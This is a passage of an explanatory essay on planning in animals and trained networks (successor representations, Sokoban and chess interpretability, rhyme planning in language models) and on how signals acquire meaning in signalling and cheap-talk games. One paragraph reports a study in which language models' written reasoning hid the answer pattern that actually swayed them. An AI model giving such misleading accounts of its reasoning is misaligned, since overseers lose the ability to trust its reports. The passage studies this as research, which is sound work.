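where R(s′) is the reward in s′. *Reward Bases* (2024) derives this in one step. If T contains the transition probabilities under the current policy, r the rewards and γ the discount (0.9 here), then V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, and collecting the terms in front of r gives M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I is the identity matrix. In the maze, M is 0.81 from the first room on the left to the left end, and the agent multiplies this by the 10 units of food.

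A planner stores the individual passages and, when it has to choose, works out where they lead. Suppose we change the maze, then carry the agent to the second room on each side and let it walk on from there, so that it sees the change without revisiting the first rooms. In one test we swap the food between the two ends. In another we swap the last two passages instead, so that the left side leads to the right-hand end and the right side to the left-hand end. Going right is best after either change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task with the same design for people.

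| Agent | Value of left and right after the food swaps | Choice | Value of left and right after the passages swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 8.1 and 3.2 | Left | 8.1 and 3.2 | Left |
| Successor representation | 3.2 and 8.1 | Right | 8.1 and 3.2 | Left |
| Planner | 3.2 and 8.1 | Right | 3.2 and 8.1 | Right |

Cached values fail both when the food moves and when the passages change, because the agent hasn't been back to the first rooms to update their totals. With the successor representation, the agent adjusts to the moved food at once by multiplying its old predictions by the new rewards, but its predictions for the first rooms still assume the old passages. The planner connects the passage it already knew to the one it has just discovered.

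The successor representation also depends on the agent's old habits. If the agent always turned left at some later fork, M predicts no visits to the branch on the right, so food that appears there adds nothing to the value of going that way. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) notes both weaknesses and cites evidence that people share them to some degree.

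*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (2023) explains that an agent can learn M by trial and error with temporal-difference learning, the same kind of gradual updating that produces cached values. However, M has an entry for every pair of states, so a maze of 1,000 rooms needs a million entries instead of 1,000 cached values. An agent that has learned M may gain little from also planning if its food moves around a fixed maze, but it has more to gain if the maze's passages often change.

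### Habitats where planning pays

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a more dangerous task, in which a prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid of cells to reach safety. The predator moved on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey, chasing it three-quarters of the time and moving at random otherwise. In open water the prey could see one to five cells ahead, while on land it could see everything that obstacles didn't hide.

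The planning prey imagined sequences of its own moves and the predator's responses, and planned again after every move. It could simulate up to 5,000 states. With four possible moves at each step, that let it look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. The habitual prey chose from sequences of moves that had led the planner to safety. It came to favour those that worked best, but it finished every sequence it started, whatever the predator did.

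In open water, planning helped more the further the prey could see, but habits based on the best planner's routes did about as well. Nearly all the successful routes kept to the edges. On land, habit matched planning in open and densely cluttered habitats, but planning led to significantly higher survival at intermediate levels of clutter, where open and closed areas form patches, as in a savanna. The prey had many possible routes there, and the best one depended on where the predator went. The planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's sight there, this behaviour disappeared and so did the advantage over habit.

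The comparison puts stored responses at a disadvantage because the habitual prey couldn't react to the predator at all. A grid of 225 cells allows only about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions. A lookup table with the best move for each could match or beat the planner in any one habitat as long as the predator stayed in view. When the predator is hidden, the best move also depends on where it was last seen, so the table would have to be larger. Each arrangement of obstacles would also need its own table, and there are about 5 × 10⁶⁷ arrangements if each cell can be either blocked or clear. The simulations therefore show that flexible responses are valuable in patchy habitats, but Mugan and MacIver tested only planning as a way of producing them. They also gave the prey a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, which a real animal would have to acquire.

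Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more useful when vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago and could see roughly a hundred times further. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) takes up the idea, noting that most of what a fish can see is already within striking distance, so speed matters more than deliberation. Mugan and MacIver's simulations make this plausible but can't show that it happened.

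Even in patchy habitats, an animal may not need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver simulated prey that followed habits in cells with few connections to the rest of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas. Their survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned at every step.

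## What planning has been found inside trained networks?

The arguments about selection suggest when planning would be useful, but they don't show that any trained network plans. Stored responses can produce the same actions as planning, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. The most detailed evidence so far comes from networks trained to play a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

### Telling a plan from a heuristic

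Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction. We would have good reason to say that it had planned a route to the lift if four things were true:

- Its internal state represents later actions as well as the next one.
- It works out where those actions would lead, and this affects which of them it keeps.
- It can drop or change a bad route before taking it.
- If we alter the represented route, it follows the altered one.

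There is stronger evidence that a network plans if altering its representation of a later step makes it change its earlier steps to suit. Finding that it represents later actions shows little. If a robot always follows the left wall, the walls determine its turns, so a probe could predict the next ten from an accurate internal map even if the robot doesn't plan. Altering the representation of the next turn also shows little, because any controller has to represent its next action somewhere.

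Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar standard. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. If an agent avoids or improves bad plans, they treat that as evidence that it evaluates plans. They do not require an explicit world model.

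### A network that learned Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 such levels by trial and error, without giving it the rules or a search procedure. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, which makes nine sequential steps of computation. It also keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation until the level ends.

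Guez and colleagues proposed to recognise planning from behaviour. They expected that a planning agent would cope with new arrangements, learn from limited data and benefit from extra computing time. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with built-in forward simulation.

The network did all three. When it was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels improved its performance by about 5%.

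We would expect these results from a planner, but they don't rule out heuristics. Local rules that slowly spread information across the board might also do better with extra time.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design and used probes to look for its plans. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode had ended.

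Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square in question, but it did far better than a probe that received the same square from the picture of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares greatly helped the picture probe but hardly helped the memory probe. The network had therefore already stored information from elsewhere on the board at the relevant square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. If a route has ten steps and there are three choices at each, a search from one end may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes.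 Two five-step searches, one from each end, examine only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 half-routes.

The arrows also changed before the agent acted on them. In one example, the network first represented a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured how plans improved across 1,000 episodes by making the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely.

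To test whether the network used the arrows, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then edited its memory, marking squares on the short route as "never" and adding an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of a similar size in random directions.

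| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Random edit | Agent pushes the box along the long route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows changed to form a new plan along that route. This is hard to explain if the arrows were a by-product of rules that responded only to the current board.

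### Thinking time and harder levels

These levels were handmade and fairly simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps in advance. When they edited the direction of a box's next push, the agent pushed it that way 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one edit worked 82.5% of the time.

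The network seemed to ignore edits that would have trapped a box. This may mean it evaluates pushes before making them, although a simple rule against trapping boxes would have the same effect. On hard levels, edits to the agent's own route worked only 7% of the time, far less often than in the handmade levels, so the plan that guides its behaviour there is mostly about the boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why thinking time helps. The network solved some levels only when given extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels, which could block the remaining boxes. With six steps to think, it avoided this mistake.

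The trained network sometimes gains extra time to plan by walking in a circle early in a level, without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan grows by about 2.0 squares per step while it circles, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other episodes. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these versions replaced much of their circling with standing still.

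This is good evidence that the network uses the time to improve its plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared several complete plans and chose the one with the highest value. They could not find where it might store a plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They had low confidence in this negative result.

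### How the network builds a path

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found much of the mechanism (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a map with one number for every square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent paths. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

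In a simplified case, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The network first marks the squares next to the box and the target, then extends the marks from both ends.

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | → | | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | | → | → | |
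| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | |

The weights that extend the path forward encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right. They are part of a world model, even though the network learned by a "model-free" method.

If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number, which the same weights spread back along the path. This weakens the path until another can replace it. If two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

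Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by intervening on them. In one level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network drew a path straight through the wall. In another, they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, and two equally good routes both stayed active. Erasing the stored contents of the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

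The network therefore represents rival routes, extends them using information about what pushes do, and rejects those that fail. Its method of choosing among the remaining routes is crude. It usually takes the shorter of two routes, but only because a shorter path tends to connect first. In one test, the researchers started it with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one, even though every extra step would reduce its reward.

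They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. This requires treating the strength of a path as the network's objective, which is a stretch because the strength mostly reflects how well a path connects and doesn't add up the rewards along it. The case for planning is stronger because the network meets all four criteria, although it evaluates consequences by doing little more than checking whether a route gets through.

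The same channels and connections appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points. Some behaviour remains unexplained, such as how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, and why moving an irrelevant obstacle slightly can change its plan.

### Larger puzzles

The network's output layer accepts only boards of the size used in training, which is 10 × 10 including the outer walls. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this layer with a simple readout that works on boards of any size and agrees with the original about 78% of the time. They then tried the network on levels from other collections:

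| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The less accurate readout and the unfamiliar style of the levels probably explain part of the poor performance, since the network solved fewer than half of the levels in this style that were within the original limits. But without retraining, it solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes it had trained on.

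Board size alone can also make the network fail. Levels that consist of one long zigzag corridor require hardly any decisions. The network solved them on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on all larger ones, however much computing time it had.

The 2025 study traced this to the path channels, where the numbers shrink as a path gets longer. On small boards, a path connects before this matters. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25, and another type of level up to 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan could get stuck in a loop. (The paper's main text credits 1.4 with solving a 40 × 40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2 as the factor that worked.)

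The method of building a path therefore carries over to larger boards, but the strength of the signal is suited to small ones. All these levels follow the same rules as the training levels. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man. This shows that the design can learn to plan in another game, but not that a planner trained on Sokoban could plan in Pac-Man.

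### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can work on a plan over many moves, but a chess network that chooses a move in one pass through its layers has much less opportunity to plan. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines such a network with an external search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program.

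"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third move of the sequence. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, for instance by adding a piece, so that the winning move no longer looked best. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying those for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying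 those for the unrelated square with the largest effect reduced the log odds by 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

One component of the network carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Other components follow the way particular pieces move. If the third move is a rook move, some pass on information about which squares the rook could reach afterwards. Blocking this information lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network therefore seems to use some of the consequences of the future move as well as the move itself. A probe could identify the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

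In this experiment, changing information about a later move affected the choice of an earlier one, which is good evidence of look-ahead. However, the edits only made the network less likely to choose the right move, whereas the edits in Sokoban made the network carry out a different plan. Jenner and colleagues also chose the puzzles because they were likely to require look-ahead, and followed only the best line of play.

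*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to other lines of play. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and there was evidence that it considered several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution, but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles had solutions that ended in checkmate.

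The same three tests showed that the look-ahead still worked in these positions. Most of the solutions sacrificed a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network recovered 71.7% of the solutions. In 97% of the puzzles, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning was higher for the correct move than for the move the network originally chose.

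The chess network represents future moves and uses them, but other influences can outweigh them. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker than in Sokoban, and nobody has shown it abandoning a bad line and building a better one. The tests used new positions in ordinary chess, so they don't show whether its look-ahead would still work if the rules changed.

### Words chosen in advance

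In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so it could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally wrote a line that ended with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word's representation, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

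The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the model was using the later word to choose the earlier ones. Choosing an ending and writing towards it is a limited kind of planning, and the experiment didn't show the model trying out a line and replacing it when it failed.

Information about later words can also be present without any planning. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). While predicting one token, a model may compute something that is useless for that token but helps with later ones, which they called pre-caching. Alternatively, whatever helps with the current token may also happen to help with later ones, which they called breadcrumbs.

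"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" distinguishes pre-caching, in which a model does extra computation now to help with later tokens, from breadcrumbs, in which the computation for the current token also happens to help with later ones. The paper compares ordinary training with training that gives no credit for computation that helps only with later tokens. If ordinary training produces much better predictions, pre-caching must account for some of the improvement. The experiments found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary text, a small language model seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, and pre-caching increased in larger models. Even pre-caching is only preparation, since a model can store a useful fact for later without working out how to use it.

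*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test for planning. The model must represent a future word or concept, and this representation must cause the model both to produce that word or concept and to write preceding text that fits it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" before it rather than "a". The study tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models were better at such tasks, and those that planned had internal features for the coming word that caused them to choose "an".

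Couplets were harder. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The researchers could induce some planning in prose by pushing the activations towards a chosen word, which worked better in larger models. The result for Claude therefore doesn't generalise to every model that can rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares three families of models and distinguishes information that a probe can detect from information that affects the output. In all three families, probes at the line break found more information relevant to planning in larger models. But even when the probes gave strong results, the model did not always use the information there. Whether it did depended on its particular size and architecture.

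Language models have met two of the four criteria, since they represent a later word and change their text when that word changes. There is much less evidence that they evaluate alternatives by their consequences or revise a hidden plan. They were also trained on enormous amounts of text resembling these tasks, so success with rhymes and articles doesn't show that the same mechanism would work in an unfamiliar domain.

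### Plans written out as text

Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more computation than a single pass through the network allows. The Sokoban network similarly gains time by walking in circles, but it stores its plan in its memory, and its path doesn't reveal the plan.

When a model writes out its plan, readers can see the future actions it proposes and may also see it reject one option and try another. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's revisions to the self-corrections in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning. A model that writes down several routes, works out where each leads and then acts on the best has planned in the sense used here, even if no single forward pass contains the whole plan.

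But a model's written plan may not determine its actions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always "A". This made the models more likely to answer "A", but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the answer. A written plan therefore needs the same test as a hidden one. We can change a step in the text, let the model continue, and see whether its later actions follow the new plan.

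## When do signals acquire meaning between agents with no shared language?

Language models learn from text in languages that people already share. It is harder to explain how agents could come to share their first signals, because they would need a language in which to agree on them. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, traces this objection to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who doubted that anyone could explain conventions of meaning without circular reasoning. David Lewis replied in 1969 that conventions can arise without agreement, and used a simple signalling game to show what such a convention would be.

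### Two states, two signals, two acts

Suppose fish gather each day in either the north bay or the south bay, with equal probability. A lookout on a hill sees which bay they are in and raises a red or a blue flag. A fishing crew in the harbour sees the flag but not the fish, and sails north or south. If the crew sails to the bay with the fish, the lookout and the crew each get a payoff of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

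The lookout (the sender) and the crew (the receiver) each have four possible strategies. The table gives the average payoff for each combination, with the lookout's strategies in the rows and the crew's in the columns.

| | Red: north, blue: south | Red: south, blue: north | Always north | Always south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North: red, south: blue | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| North: blue, south: red | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
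| Always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always blue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis used the term "signalling systems" for the two combinations that always succeed. In a signalling system, either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. "Always red" combined with "always north" is also an equilibrium, since neither player can do better by changing alone, but the flag carries no information. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender sends the same signal in different states.

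Neither flag has a meaning in advance. The payoffs depend only on where the fish are and where the boat goes, so swapping the colours everywhere would not change the game. A flag acquires meaning when the players' strategies reliably link it to a bay and a direction. Even then, we could translate the red flag in the first signalling system as either "the fish are in the north" or "sail north". *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* argues that the basic game leaves the meaning of its signals unclear in this way.

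Lewis thought people could settle on a code because one option stands out. For example, you could warn others about quicksand by sinking a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objects that passers-by would already have to see the scarecrow as a person in danger, so the signal has some meaning before the convention starts. Lewis also relied on common knowledge to explain why people keep to a code, meaning that each player knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how players who can't yet communicate would come to know this.

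### Learning without foresight

Much simpler players can give signals meaning without common knowledge. In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied players who choose by drawing balls from urns. In our example, the lookout has an urn for each bay, and each starts with one red ball and one blue ball. The crew has an urn for each flag, and each starts with one "north" ball and one "south" ball. Each day, the lookout draws a ball from the urn for the bay where the fish are and raises the flag of the same colour. The crew then draws a ball from the urn for that flag and sails to the bay named on the ball. Both players put their balls back, and if the boat found the fish, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn.

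Here are four possible rounds. Red balls are listed before blue ones in the lookout's urns, and "north" balls before "south" ones in the crew's urns.

| Round | Fish | Flag | Boat | Lookout's north urn | Lookout's south urn | Crew's red urn | Crew's blue urn | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | South | Red | South | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.51 |
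| 2 | North | Red | South | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | North | Blue | North | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | South | Red | South | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 0.59 |

The first success was luck, but it made a red signal slightly more likely when the fish were in the south, and the crew slightly more likely to sail south in response. The players are now moving towards the code in which red means south.

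To see why this drift continues, let NR be the number of red balls in the lookout's north urn, SB the number of blue balls in the south urn, and so on. The chance of success is

1/2 + (NR × SB − NB × SR)² ÷ (2 × the product of the four urns' totals)

After round 4 this is 1/2 + (1 × 1 − 2 × 3)² ÷ (2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3), or about 0.59. The difference in brackets is zero when the flags carry no information. Argiento and colleagues show that once it is nonzero, learning on average pushes the players further in the same direction. The random draws keep them from staying at zero.

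The proportion of successful rounds provably approaches 1 with probability 1, and each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

These players don't plan, and they have no model of each other. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, note that such learners need to observe only their own payoffs and may not know that anyone else is involved. They still communicate in the full sense, because a flag's effect on the crew explains why the lookout uses it. The lookout comes to raise the red flag for the south because earlier red flags sent the boat to the right place.

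### When populations copy success

Natural selection can replace individual learning. Imagine a large population of lookouts and another of crews, who meet at random and reproduce according to their payoffs. The standard model is the replicator dynamics. If xᵢ is the share of a population that uses strategy i, that share changes at the rate

xᵢ × (average payoff of strategy i − average payoff in the population)

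Suppose 60% of lookouts use red for north and blue for south, the other 40% use the opposite code, and the crews are divided in the same way. Lookouts with the majority code succeed 60% of the time and those with the minority code 40%, for an average of 52%. The majority's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.048. The same happens among the crews, and the two majorities reinforce each other until one code takes over. Huttegger proved that when the two states are equally likely, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system.

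That result depends on the bays being equally likely to hold the fish. Suppose the fish are in the north bay on 90% of days. A crew that ignores the flags and always sails north succeeds 90% of the time. Sailing south on blue does better only if the fish are more likely to be in the south than in the north when the flag is blue. Even if the lookouts always raise blue when the fish are in the south, they would also have to raise red on more than eight-ninths of the days when the fish are in the north. When the bays are equally likely, any consistent difference in how lookouts use the flags is enough.

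If the lookouts start out too inconsistent, crews that always sail north take over. A lookout's payoff then no longer depends on which flag she raises, so selection stops favouring informative flags. Huttegger showed that a whole region of starting points leads to this kind of outcome. Skyrms observes in *Signals* (2010) that pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal, but also lowers the players' payoffs less. If there is a 99% chance that the fish are in the north, flags could raise the crew's success rate by only one percentage point.

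Mutation, meaning random changes of strategy, can establish communication where it would otherwise fail. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) added a small, steady rate of mutation to each population. If receivers mutate at least as often as senders, almost every starting point leads close to a signalling system. But if receivers mutate much less often than senders, a state with almost no communication can be stable. This makes sense because if a few crews (the receivers) happen to respond to flags, lookouts (the senders) have a reason to use them informatively. Crews have a reason to ignore flags that lookouts choose at random.

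Individual learners also seem to get stuck in the same way. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, when the states were not equally likely, players learning by urn reinforcement sometimes ended up with a receiver that ignored the signal.

### Three or more states

With three bays and three flags, the players can get stuck even if the fish are equally likely to be in any bay. Suppose the lookout raises a red flag for both the first and the second bay, and either a blue or a green flag for the third. The crew picks the first or second bay at random when it sees red, and sails to the third when it sees blue or green. The boat finds the fish two-thirds of the time.

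The players use two flags for the third bay, though one of them could distinguish the other two bays. If only the lookout changes and starts using blue for the second bay, the crew will still sail to the third when it sees blue. The crew will then find the fish every time they are in the third bay, half the time they are in the first, and never when they are in the second, so the success rate falls to one half. If only the crew changes and treats blue as the second bay, it will miss half the fish in the third. To do better, both would have to change at once. Barrett and Zollman (2008) use a case like this in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* to explain partial pooling equilibria, in which some signals are precise and others are ambiguous.

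Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, proved that the replicator dynamics can become trapped in suboptimal signaling systems, where several states of the world may share a signal or several signals may stand for the same state. However, Pawlowitsch also showed that some inefficient arrangements can't last. For example, a signal can't remain unused while the receiver never infers one of the states, because senders and receivers could start using the spare signal for that state without disturbing anything else. Huttegger found that the results for the replicator dynamics largely carry over to broader classes of evolutionary dynamics. Jaeger (2008) found that some starting points still lead to suboptimal equilibria when signals have different costs.

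Argiento and colleagues had left open whether urn learners could also get permanently stuck with three states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that they can. If we draw a line between each state and every signal the sender keeps using for it, the states and signals form connected groups. Learning has a positive probability of ending in any arrangement where each group contains only one state or only one signal. If the states are equally likely, such an arrangement's success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. The three-bay example has two groups, so its success rate is 2/3. With five states and five signals, one ambiguous signal and one pair of synonyms leave four groups and a success rate of 80%.

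Barrett and Zollman report how often this happens in simulations, with 1,000 runs of a million rounds for each size of game:

| States and signals | Runs that failed | Success rate in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | About 2/3 |
| 4 | 21.9% | About 3/4 |
| 8 | 59.4% | Mostly between 0.75 and 0.875 |

The stated cutoff for a failed run is a success rate below 0.8, although the detailed results for eight states fit a cutoff of 0.875. Even failed runs did far better than guessing, which would succeed one time in eight with eight states. Perfect codes become rare as the number of states grows, but the players nearly always learn to communicate something.

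Whether signals acquire meaning depends heavily on the learning rule. Ordinary urn players never lose balls, so old partial successes keep influencing them. Barrett and Zollman tried a rule in which players add two balls after a success and remove one after a failure. In the game with eight states, this increased the proportion of runs with a success rate above 0.875 from 40.6% to 88.8%. They also tested a rule, based on psychological experiments, in which old rewards gradually lose influence and players judge each payoff against what they have come to expect. With three states, between 0% and 3.5% of these runs failed, depending on how much each reward also strengthened the options the player hadn't chosen.

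Small populations can also escape from poor codes more easily than populations in the replicator dynamics, because that model assumes an essentially infinite population without chance events. Huttegger and colleagues describe a result by Pawlowitsch for small populations under weak selection. If everyone uses an imperfect code, some mutant strategy always has a better chance of taking over than luck alone would give it, whereas no mutant has this advantage against a perfect code.

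Simple learning and selection *can* produce meaningful signals between agents with the same interests, but perfect signalling is guaranteed only in special cases. It is easier to infer communication from success. If the receiver sees only the signal and succeeds more often than it could by always choosing the best single act, the signals must carry information. If the fish are in the north on 90% of days, a crew that finds them on 95% of days must be getting information from the flags.

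### Cheap talk between agents who want different things

The lookout has no reason to mislead the crew. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk, signals that are free to send and commit no one to anything, in cases where the sender and receiver disagree about what the receiver should do.

Suppose an engineer knows the cost of a bridge repair, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to £1 million. The council sees only the engineer's message and decides how much to pay. If s is the true cost and a is the payment, both in millions of pounds, the council wants to minimise (a − s)². The engineer wants the payment to exceed the cost by £50,000, and so wants to minimise (a − s − b)², where the bias b is 1/20.

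Exact reports can't stay credible. If the council believed every figure, the engineer would add £50,000 to each one. The council would learn to subtract £50,000, and the engineer would then have a reason to add more. But a vague message can be believable, because the next higher message may lead to a payment that is more than even the engineer wants.

Suppose each message covers a range of costs. The council's best response is to pay the middle of the range. At the boundary x between two ranges, the engineer must be indifferent between their messages, so the engineer's ideal payment, x + b, must lie exactly halfway between the two payments. If the lower range has length l and the upper one has length l′, the payments are x − l/2 and x + l′/2, and the point halfway between them is x + (l′ − l)/4. Therefore

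l′ = l + 4b

Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length l, the lengths add up to Nl + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since l has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

With b = 1/20, this means that N(N − 1) must be less than 10. Three messages satisfy the condition and four do not. The most informative equilibrium is therefore:

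| Message | True cost | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Small repair" | Up to £133,000 | £67,000 |
| "Medium repair" | £133,000 to £467,000 | £300,000 |
| "Large repair" | Over £467,000 | £733,000 |

If the repair costs £300,000, the engineer would like £350,000. Calling it a large repair would bring in £733,000, which is much further from £350,000 than £300,000 is. The engineer could use a hundred different phrases, but in equilibrium they would lead to at most three different payments.

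The three messages reduce the council's typical (root-mean-square) error from £289,000 to £126,000. A smaller bias allows more precise communication. With a bias of £10,000, up to seven messages can be informative, and with a bias of £1,000, up to 22 can. With a bias of £250,000 or more, cheap talk cannot convey any information.

The game also always has an equilibrium in which the council ignores everything the engineer says. Crawford and Sobel's analysis shows how much communication is possible, but not whether two agents will reach it. Huttegger and Zollman criticise equilibrium analysis in general for not modelling the process that would lead to the equilibrium.

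### Paying to be believed

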